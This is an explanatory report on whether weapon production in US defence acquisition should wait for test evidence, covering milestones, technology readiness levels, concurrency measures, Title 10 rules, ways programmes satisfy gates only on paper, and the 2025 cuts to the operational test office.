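# Should production wait for proof? Technical maturity and production decisions in defence acquisition and AI

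## What does it mean to make production wait for evidence?

Defence acquisition is the process by which a government develops and buys equipment for its armed forces. One of its oldest disputes is whether to order a new weapon in quantity before testing is finished. Ordering early gets the weapon to soldiers sooner, but faults found in the remaining tests may have to be repaired in weapons already built. If the government finishes the tests first, it has only a few prototypes to repair, but soldiers wait longer. The US Army ordered early with DIVAD, an anti-aircraft gun of the 1980s, and had bought 146 of them by the time the programme ended in 1985, after tests raised doubts about the gun's effectiveness. Glass describes the case in *Concurrent Weapons Development and Production* (1988), a study for the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which provides budget analysis to the US Congress.

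Making production wait for evidence means putting an evidence gate before a production commitment. A production commitment is a decision, costly to reverse, to spend money on building a system in quantity. An evidence gate is a decision point that a programme may pass only after showing specified evidence, such as test results. Placing the gate is difficult because a weapon programme commits to production in several steps over many years, and less can be undone after each step.

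### The stages of a weapon programme

The US Department of Defense instruction *Major Capability Acquisition* (2020) sets out the standard route for acquiring a large weapon and divides a programme into phases. A single official, the milestone decision authority, decides whether the programme may enter the next phase. The department began a broad overhaul of acquisition in November 2025, but the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* shows no revision of this instruction since 2021.

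A programme starts with studies of the alternatives and enters technology development after a decision called Milestone A. Several companies normally compete to show that the new technologies work in a relevant environment. Engineers can give each technology a technology readiness level (TRL) from 1 (basic principles observed) to 9 (proven in operation). The contracts at this point are for studies and prototypes, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*. The government can still drop a technology, a supplier or the whole idea and lose little more than the cost of that work. If a technology for a major component looks likely to delay the weapon, officials have to mature it separately from the programme.

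Milestone B opens product development, which the department calls engineering and manufacturing development. The programme now formally exists, with an approved baseline. The government awards contracts for a complete design and pays for detailed drawings, software and pre-production prototypes. Cancelling at this stage wastes the development money but leaves no fleet to repair, and fixing a flaw means redesigning the product and rebuilding some prototypes. But officials must already find the risks low enough to support "a commitment to design, development and production", and in the same decision they approve the size of the first production run, before engineers have finished the detailed design.

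Milestone C authorises production contracts and low-rate initial production, a limited first run that supplies test articles and prepares the production line. The deciding official considers the developmental test results, any early trials with users, and whether the production design is stable. Fixing a flaw found after this point may mean retrofitting units already built as well as changing the design. The official can still stop the run or hold it at its approved size, but Glass observed that few programmes are cancelled once they have approval for low-rate production. *Weapons Acquisition* (1994), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, found that starting low-rate production sharply narrows the options of the department and Congress if a system proves deficient. GAO argued that the key production decision belongs at that point,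 and it asked Congress to require some operational testing beforehand.

"Low-rate" production has not always meant small quantities. Congress told the department to buy minimum quantities in this phase because it worried about large purchases before adequate testing. But GAO's *Weapons Acquisition* (1997) reported that the department in practice treated any production before the end of initial operational tests as low-rate, with little regard to the number bought each year. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2001) reported that the Navy had sometimes bought and fielded more than half the total quantity of an information system before operational testing was complete.

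In operational testing, typical users test a weapon under realistic conditions, whereas in developmental testing, engineers check in a controlled setting whether the design meets its technical specification. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* sets conditions meant to keep operational tests credible. The contractor's employees may not take part, except in support roles they would also have in combat, and computer modelling or simulation alone does not count. An independent Director of Operational Test and Evaluation then reports whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The programme pays for the tests, and production may continue during them. A bad result can still lead to a redesign, a smaller order or cancellation, but the longer the tests take, the more units there may be to retrofit.

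Full-rate production is production at the planned rate. Under Title 10, a major weapon programme may not go beyond low-rate production until initial operational testing is complete and the report of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has reached the Secretary of Defense and the defence committees of Congress. The law does not require the weapon to pass the tests. Under the department's own instruction, the milestone decision authority judges whether performance and reliability are acceptable. After approval, the government buys in economic quantities, so a flaw found late can affect most of the fleet, and the government can reverse its decision mainly for units the factory has not yet built.

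Fielding means handing the weapon to the units that will use it. The usual marker is initial operational capability, the date when the first unit can use and maintain the system. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that major US programmes take over 12 years on average to deliver a capability. After fielding, spending shifts to training, maintenance and eventual disposal. The armed forces can still withdraw a faulty weapon, but that means taking it from people who have trained on it and may depend on it.

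Ships and spacecraft fit this sequence badly. A ship costs too much to build just for testing, so the first one is tested and then enters service. The department may combine Milestones B and C for such programmes, which puts the decision to develop and the first decision to build in the same review.

### Overlap between development and production

Concurrency is overlap between developing or testing a system and producing it. Glass found at least some concurrency in nearly all the major US programmes that had recently begun full-scale development. The two timelines below show an invented programme with eight years of development, the last two of which include initial operational testing. The timelines differ only in the date of the production decision.

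```
HIGH OVERLAP
Year                  0   1   2   3   4   5   6   7   8   9   10  11
Development           ================================
Operational testing                           ========
Production                                      ===================>

LOW OVERLAP
Year                  0   1   2   3   4   5   6   7   8   9   10  11
Development           ================================
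Operational testing                           ========
Production                                           ==============>
```

To compare real programmes, Glass needed a number. He considered elapsed development time and money spent, and rejected both because delays and interruptions in a long programme distort them. He settled on progress in testing, which is closer to the question of whether a weapon is ready for production. His measure is the share of initial operational testing left to complete after the authorisation of production:

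C = (t₂ − p) ÷ (t₂ − t₁) × 100

where t₁ is the start of initial operational testing, t₂ is its end and p is the date of approval for low-rate production. In both timelines testing runs for 24 months, from month 72 to month 96. With high overlap, approval comes in month 78, so C = (96 − 78) ÷ (96 − 72) × 100 = 18 ÷ 24 × 100 = 75. With low overlap, approval comes in month 93 and C = 3 ÷ 24 × 100 = 12.5. Glass called a score of 66 or more high and a score below 33 low. Of the 31 major programmes he surveyed, 13 were highly concurrent.

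Glass sets p, the start of production, at low-rate approval because so few programmes turn back after it. Some experts would set it earlier, when the government first pays for materials and parts that take a long time to deliver. That payment can precede approval by a year or more, but Congress may still decline to fund the production itself. Others would wait for the full-rate decision because the commitment isn't complete until then.

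The measure has some limitations. It uses planned testing time because complete records of the number of tests did not exist, so an easy month counts the same as a month with the hardest trial. A score of 100 means that all initial operational testing follows approval, whether by a day or by three years. Glass's scale also fits the procedures of his time, when operational testing began during full-scale development. The department's current model places initial operational testing after Milestone C, so a programme that followed it exactly would score 100. A high score today can therefore simply mean that officials followed the standard procedure.

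### Three things a gate can hold back

A gate can delay the start of product development, production in quantity, or deployment. All three are called waiting for proof, but they require different evidence and protect different things.

A gate on product development keeps a government from designing a whole system around a part that may never work. It requires evidence about individual technologies, well before there is a complete weapon to test. In 2006 GAO criticised the department for having no defined phase for moving technologies from the laboratory to a programme. Acquisition staff took on immature technologies and developed the product at the same time, which GAO called a significant cause of poor cost and schedule results. A programme can pass such a gate honestly and still produce a bad weapon, because parts that work separately may fail together.

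A gate before production in quantity protects money and the chance to change the design while changes are cheap. The evidence has to come from the whole system and from the factory. Milestone C, which comes before a small commitment, and the full-rate decision, which comes before a large one, are both gates of this kind. Production can also stop after it has started. In 2012 GAO reported that flight-test failures had forced the US Missile Defense Agency to suspend or slow production of three of the four interceptors it was then making.

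A gate on use protects the people who will rely on the weapon. The US Army's gate is materiel release, which assures that a system is safe, suitable and supportable before it reaches soldiers. McCallum (2026), in *Army Signs Streamlined MRP Aligning Authority with PAEs to Accelerate Capability Delivery*, describes how the Army loosened the procedure after a six-month pilot with 26 programmes. Programme teams now choose the requirements relevant to their system from a library, instead of starting with a long checklist and arguing for items to be removed. The executive who decides on release is also accountable for delivering the equipment. One drone programme in the pilot delivered more than eight months faster. McCallum says safety standards are intact, but he works in the office that led the pilot, and his evidence is about speed and workload.

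A gate on building does little to control use. Title 10 expressly covers cases where the department sends a weapon into operational use before the full-rate decision. The Director must then report on the tests as soon as practicable after the decision to use it, so soldiers may have the weapon before Congress has the report. A factory can also build units that stay in storage until someone certifies them as safe. A government that worries mainly about wasting money would therefore put its strictest gates in a different place from one that worries mainly about giving soldiers defective equipment.

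### The case for gates and the case against

Supporters of gates argue that acting on what tests reveal costs least early in a programme. If tests reveal a major flaw after production has started, the factory may have to stop while engineers change the design and retrofit the finished units, and the programme can end up slower than one that had waited. GAO wrote in 1994 that early low-rate production had left the US military with large inventories of unsatisfactory weapons and some combat troops with substandard equipment. In *DOD Acquisition Reform* (2021), GAO argues that programmes are more likely to succeed if the technology, time and money available at the start match what the weapon must do. Gates also restrain people who have their own reasons to hurry. Glass noted that managers may want to see a weapon delivered before they change jobs, and that contractors want the government to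 commit production money as soon as possible.

Opponents argue that waiting does harm that test reports do not record. An enemy may field something new before the weapon arrives, or the weapon may be close to obsolete by then. A longer programme pays overhead for longer and gives officials more chances to change the design or cut the budget, while overlapping development with production lets design engineers and production staff solve problems together. Early commitment has sometimes worked. The Army's Pershing I missile got production approval more than two years before field testing began, and Glass reports that it met its most critical goals without significant cost increases or delays. The current US leadership leans towards moving faster. In the U.S. Air Force's *DAF puts acquisition on wartime footing*, from January 2026, officials present their reforms as a move from a "compliance-based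 process" to one that puts speed of delivery first.

The question now arises for AI because developers can put a new model into wide use within months, while even specialists poorly understand how it works internally. Armed forces are also buying systems that contain AI, and the Defense Acquisition University lists a February 2025 guidebook on testing them during development.

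## How is technical maturity measured?

An evidence gate needs a standard for judging the evidence. US agencies mostly judge individual technologies by the nine technology readiness levels. NASA created the scale in the 1970s, and it was formalized in 1989, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025). Each level describes what engineers have built and tested successfully, how much of the surrounding system they connected to it, and how closely the test conditions resembled real use.

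### A readiness assessment, step by step

GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) describes how to turn design documents and test results into scores. The programme manager or the technology's developer drafts a plan that sets out the assessment's purpose, its definitions and how dissenting views will be handled. A team independent of the programme then carries out the assessment.

The team starts by identifying the critical technologies. The Department of Defense defines a technology as critical if the system depends on it to meet operational requirements and the technology or its application is new or poses a major technical risk. Hardware, software and processes can all qualify. A familiar technology can also qualify if its form or function has changed or if it will be used in an unfamiliar environment.

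Suppose an army wants a small missile for shooting down drones. The team works through a breakdown of the whole missile and lists five critical technologies: the rocket motor, the steering system, the data link, the warhead and the seeker (the sensor that finds the target). The casing is necessary but ordinary, so the team leaves it off the list. The team records why it left things out so that others can check its choices.

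The team and the programme manager then agree on what kinds of evidence would demonstrate each level, and the team collects test reports, analyses, requirements and schematics. It has to check whether the seeker in the test resembled the one the missile will carry, and whether the test conditions were demanding enough. For example, detecting a drone from a laboratory bench does not show that a seeker can withstand the vibration of a launch.

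The team scores each technology separately, using only evidence it has verified, and writes a report. Managers check the facts and respond in writing, noting any disagreement with the scores. The Department of Defense's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guidebook* (2023) also provides for a review by the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The report should reach the deciding official before the decision meeting. If a technology is immature, the programme can switch to a mature alternative, relax the requirement or give the technology more time.

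The scores go out of date within one to six months, depending on the technology, according to experts who advised GAO. An assessment also doesn't measure whether the programme can meet its cost and schedule goals.

### The nine levels, and the step from 6 to 7

The table condenses the definitions in GAO's 2026 assessment of weapon programmes.

| Level | What has happened so far |
|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers have observed and reported the basic principles. |
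| 2 | Someone has proposed a practical use, with little or no proof. |
| 3 | Analysis and laboratory studies support the separate elements. |
| 4 | The basic components work together in a laboratory, in a rough version. |
| 5 | The components work alongside fairly realistic supporting parts in a simulated environment. |
| 6 | A representative model or prototype works in a relevant environment, such as a high-fidelity laboratory. |
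| 7 | A prototype at or near the planned system works in an operational environment, such as an aircraft, a vehicle or space. |
| 8 | The technology works in its final form under expected conditions. |
| 9 | The technology works in its final form under mission conditions. |

GAO's *Best Practices* (1999) illustrates the upper levels with an invented aircraft radio. At level 5 the radio works, but its parts are wired by hand on a sheet of plywood. At level 6 engineers have built a generic model and shown that it works in a laboratory. At level 7 the components are in a case like the final one, and the radio works aboard a stand-in for the intended aircraft. At level 8 the finished radio is in the real cockpit, next to the equipment it has to work with. At level 9 it has worked on several test missions.

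Both the test object and its surroundings become more realistic between levels 6 and 7. A level 6 test uses a relevant environment, which the assessment team bases on the aspects of real use it considers risky for the technology, so the test covers only dangers the team anticipated. A level 7 test can also expose the technology to other dangers, but only those that occur during the trial.

GAO recommended in 1999 that key technologies reach level 7 before the department commits to developing and producing a weapon. Most of the leading commercial firms it studied waited for level 8. The Air Force Research Laboratory accepted level 6 for an earlier phase of a weapon programme, but wanted level 7 for engineering and manufacturing development. GAO argued that at level 7 managers can concentrate on fitting the parts together and proving the design, while at lower levels they are still finding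 out whether the parts work.

The Virginia-class submarine shows how much of a design can depend on one part. A conventional periscope takes up a column of space through every deck and largely determines where the control room goes. The Navy wanted to remove these constraints by replacing it with sensors connected by cable. It tested the new periscope at sea on another submarine in 1992 and 1993, and made it a requirement for the Virginia class only in 1995. If the Navy had designed the submarine around an untested periscope that then failed, it would have had to redesign the submarine drastically.

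The department's 2003 policy set a lower bar. It accepted a demonstration in a relevant environment and only preferred an operational one, according to GAO's follow-up on its recommendations. An older Department of Defense guide describes a legal requirement with the same minimum, under which the deciding official had to certify before Milestone B that the technology had worked in a relevant environment. GAO has not always insisted on level 7 either. Its 2020 guide says technologies typically move into a product at level 6 or above, and preferably at level 7.

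GAO makes an exception for satellites and accepts level 6, because their operational environment is space. Without a launch, engineers can only build a prototype and test it on the ground. A satellite technology at level 6 therefore still has the unknowns that a test in space would have removed. GAO also acknowledged in 1999 that a lower level may be enough if a programme has plenty of time and money, and that a higher one may be necessary if the whole product depends on a single technology.

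### Why an average score misleads

Suppose the assessment of the anti-drone missile gives these scores: motor 9, steering 8, data link 8, warhead 7, seeker 5. The average is

(9 + 8 + 8 + 7 + 5) ÷ 5 = 37 ÷ 5 = 7.4

This average is above GAO's threshold of 7, yet the army has no evidence that the missile can find a drone outside a simulated environment. The missile needs a working seeker, however mature its motor is. The team could even raise the average to 46 ÷ 6, or about 7.7, without improving the seeker, by splitting the motor into two technologies and scoring each at 9. Reporting that 80 per cent of the critical technologies are mature would mislead in the same way.

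Averaging also treats the levels as equal steps, which they are not. GAO reports that moving up a single level can take several years and gets harder as a technology approaches maturity. The seeker's two missing levels could take longer than all the work left on the other four technologies.

For programmes with several critical technologies, GAO's 2026 chart plots the lowest score. The missile would be plotted at 5 because of its seeker. But a missile with all five technologies at level 5 would get the same score and need far more work, so the official also needs the full list of scores and the evidence behind them. The army could then fit an older seeker with a shorter range, or hold the programme until the new one has flown. GAO's 1999 report describes precedents for both choices. The Navy kept an existing weapon ejection system for the Virginia class when the new one failed to mature,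 and the satellite maker Hughes put off a new model until its solar cells were ready, which took more than ten years.

### Evidence about the design and the factory

Even if all five technologies reach level 7, the missile may lack a finished design or a factory able to build it. GAO therefore looks for different evidence as a programme advances. Its *Best Practices Using a Knowledge-Based Approach to Improve Weapon Acquisition* (2004) describes three "knowledge points", drawn mainly from successful commercial firms. These firms stop developing a product if the evidence no longer supports the original case for it.

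GAO's first knowledge point is a match between needs and resources before product development starts. The main evidence of a match is that the key technologies have reached level 7. In 2003 GAO also asked for cost and schedule estimates based on a preliminary design. It considers the decision to start development the most important of the three, because a mismatch at the start causes problems throughout development.

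The design has to be stable about midway through development. GAO checks whether engineers have completed at least 90 per cent of the engineering drawings by the critical design review, the meeting to decide whether the detailed design is ready for the next phase. Drawings show a manufacturer what the product looks like, how its components connect, and which materials and processes it needs. If many are missing, the design is still changing. Because complete drawings can still be wrong, GAO's *Best Practices* (2002) also calls for prototype tests and a failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers work out how each part might fail and what would happen if it did. It also calls for manufacturing staff and key suppliers to confirm that the drawings are complete.

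The developer has to show by the production decision that a factory can make the product reliably, at the planned cost and quality. GAO wants all key manufacturing processes to be in statistical control, and defines this to include making parts consistently within tolerance. Statisticians usually test separately whether a process is stable and whether its parts are within tolerance. For example, a machine might be meant to drill holes between 19.95 and 20.05 millimetres wide. If every hole measures between 20.07 and 20.09, the process is stable but every part is out of tolerance.

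GAO also wants a production-representative prototype, one that closely matches what the factory will deliver. Users or testers try it in an operational environment, and it has to meet its reliability goal before production begins. A hand-built prototype is weaker evidence, because skilled technicians can correct small misfits that an assembly line would repeat in every unit. Manufacturing readiness levels are a separate ten-level scale for rating knowledge about the factory. A technology that works but can't be made in quantity can score high on technology readiness and low on manufacturing readiness.

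### Where the scores go wrong

The Army's M-SHORAD Increment 3 programme is developing a missile to replace the Stinger, a short-range anti-aircraft weapon. Raytheon and Lockheed Martin are building competing prototypes, and the Army plans to choose one after an operational assessment in the summer of 2027. In July 2026 GAO reported that the programme office, in its own assessment, had rated some critical technologies as less mature than the contractors had. Officials could not say definitively why, but suggested that the contractors may interpret maturity less strictly.

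Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to 'struggle' with key weapons development timelines* pointed out that GAO did not elaborate on the discrepancy. It is therefore hard to tell how much the discrepancy matters. The programme expects to start production in the second quarter of fiscal year 2028 and to have all its critical technologies fully mature only by the fourth, so production could start before the last technology is ready even if everything goes to plan. An official who relied on the contractors' scores would have underestimated that risk.

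Honest assessors can also disagree. GAO notes in its guide that terms such as "relevant environment" mean different things in different organisations. Incentives can skew assessments too. Contractors may be too optimistic, especially before the government awards a contract, and programme managers may accept an immature technology because its promised performance helps them win funding. More testing can also lower a score. In a US weather satellite programme, only one of 14 critical technologies was mature at the start, and the contractor's later tests showed that one of the 14 was less mature than people had thought.

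GAO's case for the scale depends partly on insiders' scores. For the 1999 report, GAO asked the managers of 23 technologies how mature each had been when it entered product development. Some already knew how the product had turned out, which may have influenced their answers. Testing whether readiness scores predict cost and delay requires a larger sample.

A programme can also avoid bad scores by not listing its critical technologies. The XM30 is the Army's planned replacement for the Bradley infantry fighting vehicle. The Army placed it on the middle tier pathway, the faster US route for prototyping and fielding, in 2018. According to GAO, the Army identified the vehicle's critical technologies only seven years later, about four years after the programme first received money. Two of the 16, a high-voltage battery and a starter motor generator, were immature. The programme completed its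 critical design review in the same reporting year, so a failure in either could now force engineers to change a detailed design. GAO found that 11 middle tier programmes had started since 2018 without naming any critical technologies, so if one of them reports no immature technologies, the reason may only be that it hasn't assessed any.

High maturity scores for individual technologies do not show that they work together. The Navy's E-130J, which will relay orders to submarines that carry nuclear missiles, combines an existing type of transport aircraft with communications equipment, much of which also already exists. The equipment proved too heavy, so the contractors are modifying it to save weight, and the first production decision has slipped by about a year. GAO's guide calls for reassessing a proven technology when its fit or environment changes, but a team that scores one technology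 at a time can easily miss a shared limit such as total weight.

The Army's Precision Strike Missile is a less clear case. Nine of its ten critical technologies were mature, yet failures in the first phase of operational testing helped delay its full-rate production decision by six months. GAO does not say whether the tenth technology, integration or something else caused the failures.

### Proposed remedies

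Independent review is the most direct answer to biased scores. Law and policy call for independent technical risk assessments of defence programmes. The Department of Defense's *Defense Technical Risk Assessment Methodology (DTRAM) Criteria Volume* (2023) gives assessors a common set of criteria, which also cover engineering reviews and the adequacy of tests. Independent assessors have less to gain from a high score, but they still depend on data from the programme and its contractors. According to GAO's guide, formal independent assessments also take more resources than internal ones. Officials can also disregard their warnings. In September 2024, independent assessors warned about integration on the E-130J and foresaw the need to save weight. The Navy acknowledged significant technical risks but awarded the development contract that December.

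Engineers have also proposed integration readiness levels, which score the connections between technologies. In the anti-drone missile, the seeker has to send the steering system accurate data fast enough for the missile to turn. The five technologies form up to ten pairs, each needing a score that assessors can justify, and some problems involve three or more parts at once. System readiness levels combine the technology and connection scores into one number, which can again hide a low score in an average. If nine connections score 8 and the link between seeker and steering scores 3, the average is 7.5 even though the missile will miss its target. GAO mentions a broader system readiness assessment for projects such as complex chemical plants, where engineers need to know that the whole process works together.

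In August 2025 the department adopted another scale, human readiness levels, which measure how ready a technology is for the people who will use it. They cover something the original scale leaves out, but each new scale also gives contractors and officials another set of definitions to argue over.

Testing the whole system avoids much of this scoring. Before finalising a design, the leading companies that GAO studied build a prototype with all the critical technologies and have users try it in an operational environment. A failed trial is harder to explain away than a disputed score. But the developer has to pay for a complete prototype first, and one or two prototypes can't show how reliable hundreds of factory-built units will be.

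## What rules hold production back, and how do programmes get past them?

Test results and readiness scores delay production only if the people who approve it have to wait for them. In the United States, both law and Defense Department policy require such waits. Since the 1960s, policy has alternated between letting testing and production overlap and requiring testing first. Congress wrote much of the present law after learning that the department was buying weapons before testing them properly.

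### How US policy changed

Before the 1960s the United States seldom overlapped development and production in peacetime. Glass lists wartime and emergency exceptions, such as the atomic bomb and the missile programmes that followed the Soviet launch of Sputnik. In *History of Concurrency*, a thesis for the Air Force Institute of Technology, Foote (1986) credits Bernard Schriever, an Air Force general who ran the ballistic missile effort, with coining the word "concurrency" in 1958. Foote argues that the term first described a special way of managing a few top-priority weapons and later came to mean any overlap between development and production.

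Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense for most of the 1960s, extended the overlap between development and production to ordinary purchases. Under his "total package procurement", companies competed for one contract covering both stages, so the department settled the terms of production before it had a weapon to test. The C-5 transport aircraft and other overlapping programmes then ran into trouble. In 1969 the department switched to "fly before you buy", which meant testing prototypes successfully before starting production. In 1970 a government panel recommended a general rule against overlap, and in 1972 Congress told the department to report operational test results before committing major weapons to production.

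By 1977 the main complaint was delay. Studies showed that weapons were taking longer than ever to develop and produce, and the Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, recommended a return to overlapping development and production. The board called this concurrency "highly desirable" if the government clearly intended to deploy the weapon when full-scale development began. That condition assumes that test results will not change the government's decision to buy the weapon.

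The board also pointed out that commercial companies saved time by overlapping phases, but this comparison leaves out how mature their technology was. Walker (2000), the head of GAO, told a Senate subcommittee in *Defense Acquisition* that leading firms, including Boeing's airliner business, insisted on working technology before starting a product. Overlapping phases is less risky for a company that already knows the parts work.

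Opinion turned back against overlapping development and production in the 1980s. Congress created the independent operational test office in 1983, as MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office* notes. The cancellation of DIVAD and faults in the B-1B bomber, another highly concurrent programme, then gave critics of overlap new examples. In 1986 the Packard Commission, a presidential commission on defence management, recommended finishing the development and testing of prototypes before production. The defence authorisation act for 1987 barred major programmes from going beyond low-rate production until they had completed initial operational testing.

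This bar did not cover low-rate production. According to GAO, Congress soon found that the department was buying a large share of some weapons as low-rate production before completing the tests. In 1989 Congress defined low-rate production as a minimum quantity and required officials to set that quantity when they approved product development. The legislators who negotiated the act added that they did not condone repeated approvals of low-rate production that eventually added up to a large share of the total order.

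### What the law requires now

Three sections of Title 10 now cover the decisions to start product development, to go beyond low-rate production and to set the size of the low-rate run. The fiscal 2026 defence authorisation act, which became law in December 2025, slightly changed the section on starting product development and left the other two as they were.

| Decision | Who decides | What the law asks for | Who may waive it |
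|---|---|---|---|
| Start product development (section 4252) | The milestone decision authority | Written confirmation that the official considered 14 factors, including whether the technology has worked in a relevant environment | Nobody; Congress deleted the waiver in December 2024 |
| Go beyond low-rate production (section 4171) | The Department of Defense, after the test director has reported | Completed initial operational testing, and the director's opinion of the tests and the weapon | Nobody; the section has no general waiver |
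| Set the low-rate quantity (section 4231) | The official who approves product development | The minimum quantity for stated purposes, with reasons if it exceeds 10 per cent of the planned total | No waiver clause; the same official can approve an increase |

The first check is weaker than it used to be. Until December 2024, the official had to certify certain facts, including that the programme's technology had worked in a relevant environment. The U.S. Code now requires the official to confirm that the listed factors "were considered". Read literally, this would let the official consider evidence that a technology has not worked and approve the programme anyway. But the official must also ensure that there is enough information to justify starting development and sound plans for reaching production. Congress must receive the written record of the decision within 15 days, and its defence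 committees can ask for an explanation.

The old law allowed the official to waive the certification to meet critical national security objectives, but every budget document for a programme with a waiver then had to state prominently that the programme had not fully met the requirements. Congress deleted the certification, the waiver and the warning, so an official can now proceed with an immature technology without an exception, and Congress gets no automatic warning in the budget. The fiscal 2026 act removed another factor, concerning the work of the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, which reviews what weapons must be able to do, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Major defense acquisition programs*.

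The change also undercuts a reform that GAO had counted as complete. In 2003 GAO recommended stronger controls on the evidence for starting development, and it later closed part of that recommendation as implemented because Congress had passed the certification law. It also closed recommendations on finished drawings and production-representative prototypes after the department issued new policies in 2007 and said more would follow. One of these policies required competing prototypes before product development, much earlier than the production decision. GAO's "implemented" label therefore does not show that officials must have this evidence today.

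The check on full-rate production is still strong on paper. The U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs* requires the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to approve the test plan in writing, including its funding, before operational testing can start. The director also decides how many units the programme must buy for the tests. The Secretary of Defense may attach comments to the director's report but cannot change it before Congress receives it. The director can waive a rule against hiring outside advisers who have worked on the same weapon, but the Defense Department's Inspector General reviews each waiver.

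Even so, a weapon does not have to pass its tests, and the restriction covers only major weapon systems and parts of the missile defence system. In 1994 GAO proposed requiring tests before low-rate production for all weapons, similar to what Congress had already required for electronic combat equipment, but section 4171 still contains no such requirement.

The limit on low-rate quantities depends heavily on judgement. Under the U.S. Code, the quantity should be the minimum needed to supply test articles, establish a production line and allow an orderly increase in output. The official sets the number years before the operational tests. An order can exceed the 10 per cent threshold, which Congress added in 1994, but the larger quantity must be explained.

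Ships and satellites have a looser rule. Their low-rate quantity is the minimum that is feasible and keeps the production base going, with no mention of test articles. Large shipbuilding commitments can also come early. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) reports that the Navy exercised options worth over $3.4 billion for six Constellation-class frigates before completing the ship's basic and functional design. In November 2025 the Navy announced it was ending work on four of the six.

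In Australia, ministers make the main decisions on whether a defence purchase goes ahead. Under the two-pass process, which Australia strengthened after the 2003 Kinnaird review of defence procurement, the government first chose which options to study in detail and later approved a specific purchase with a budget and schedule. In the US, a defence official makes the equivalent decisions, while Congress controls the money year by year. Ministers may find it easier to refuse a purchase than the programme's own department would. But the second pass comes before the main contract, so for a new design ministers too must decide before anyone can test the finished product.

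### Meeting a gate in form only

A programme can satisfy the wording of these rules without the evidence. The simplest way is to report a condition as met when the test results leave this in doubt. In 1995 the Army planned to begin low-rate production of a ground station for Joint STARS, an aircraft that tracks vehicles by radar. GAO's *Production of Joint STARS LGSM* (1995) found that the station had not met all the department's conditions for production. GAO also questioned whether it had met the ones that officials reported as met.

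Officials can also use the low-rate label for a large order. The original plan for the Advanced Medium Range Air-to-Air Missile called for 810 missiles over two years of low-rate production. The phase lasted six years and produced more than 4,100, about five times the plan. Later, the Air Force planned to buy 80 F-22 fighters, or 18 per cent of the fleet, before the end of initial operational testing, at an estimated cost of $12.4 billion, according to GAO's *Tactical Aircraft*. The F-22 had entered development before Congress introduced the 10 per cent threshold.

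The department disputed GAO's conclusions about low-rate production in 1994. It questioned the size of the problem and argued that mandatory tests or fixed limits on quantity could slow or stop production lines. GAO accepted that pausing production might be very costly for complex products that take a long time to build and are bought in small numbers. For those, it suggested testing the main subsystems on other vehicles or aircraft first. The objection to pausing production is weaker for missiles built by the thousand.

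It was also weak for the Family of Medium Tactical Vehicles, a range of Army trucks. In December 1994 the Army wanted to buy more of them under low-rate production, although it had not yet shown that they were suitable for field use. GAO pointed out in *FMTV Low Rate Initial Production* (1994) that the existing contract already covered enough trucks to keep production going until the scheduled tests were over. The Army could therefore have waited for the results before ordering more.

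Programmes can also lower the requirement. GAO reported in 2026 that programmes under pressure from rising costs and delays have generally cut quantities, scaled back promised capabilities and accepted deficient systems. A weapon can then pass an easier standard than the one Congress funded. GAO describes a general pattern, and some of these changes may have been sensible. A change is a way around the gate if officials make it because the weapon failed, even though users still need the original performance.

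An official has to sign a waiver, so waivers are more open than a generous reading of "minimum quantity", which may look like ordinary compliance. Since 2022, a programme that puts both development and low-rate production under one fixed-price contract may have only one batch of low-rate production. The head of acquisition in the Army, Navy or Air Force, or a designated official, can waive this limit but must give Congress written reasons within 30 days, so Congress can count these exceptions.

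### Why managers prefer not to know

Walker's testimony offers an explanation for why people look for these routes. A new weapon competes with others for money, so its supporters have reason to promise performance that clearly sets it apart, and that performance often depends on immature technology. They also have to give detailed forecasts of cost and schedule when they know least about the weapon. These forecasts are uncertain enough that managers can adjust them to fit the available budget. The competition resumes each year, and managers come to see success as securing the next instalment of funding.

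Walker said that in the department, missing knowledge "can be perceived as better than knowing that problems exist". Suppose, for example, that the manager of the anti-drone missile can test the immature seeker in flight in March, before Congress votes on next year's money, or in November, after the vote. A success in March would gain the manager little, because the budget request already assumes that the seeker works, but a failure could cost the programme its funding. A failure in November would cost the army more, since the factory may have begun work, but the manager would already have the money.

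Managers' short tenures make this worse. Walker said engineering and manufacturing development could take eight to ten years and usually needed several managers. The manager who promised a cost and a date therefore rarely had to meet them. Commercial firms, by contrast, aimed to finish development within a few years and risked losing customers if a product was late or disappointing.

Walker gave the example of the Brilliant Antiarmor Submunition, an Army weapon for attacking tanks. Its key technologies were very immature when the programme began, and problems with them were a main cause of an 88 per cent rise in cost and a 62 per cent slip in schedule.

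His account rests on hundreds of GAO reviews and on comparisons with firms GAO chose for their success. This is good evidence of what the department did, but it does not show that incentives were the cause. Foote interviewed 20 Air Force managers in the 1980s, and most supported overlap if it was necessary to counter a threat to national security. They worked on concurrent programmes and a staff officer had recommended them, so the sample may have left out sceptics. Still, their answers suggest that some managers commit early because they believe the weapon is urgently needed.

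Contractors gain from an early production commitment because it brings larger orders and makes the programme harder to cancel. They also have a legitimate concern that skilled workers may leave during a gap between development and production. Section 4231 addresses this concern by allowing low-rate production to build up a production base. But the same concern can be used to justify orders that the tests do not yet support. GAO found in its 2026 report that the department often awards large development contracts quickly in the name of preserving the defence industry, and that it also spends money quickly to avoid losing it to another programme.

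Legislators have reasons both to demand testing and to keep production going. Congress wrote the testing laws because it did not want to pay for weapons that failed, and independent test reports help its committees question the department. But cancelling or delaying an order can lead to job losses in the places members represent. A member can support strict testing in general and still oppose a pause at the local factory. Walker named Congress, the Secretary's office and the armed services among the bodies that would have to change the incentives.

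### The 2025 cuts to the test office

The rule on full-rate production relies on a small office with the expertise to challenge the armed services. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. In a memo quoted in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that the law did not require. He argued that this work made it harder for the department to get the best weapons to soldiers quickly.

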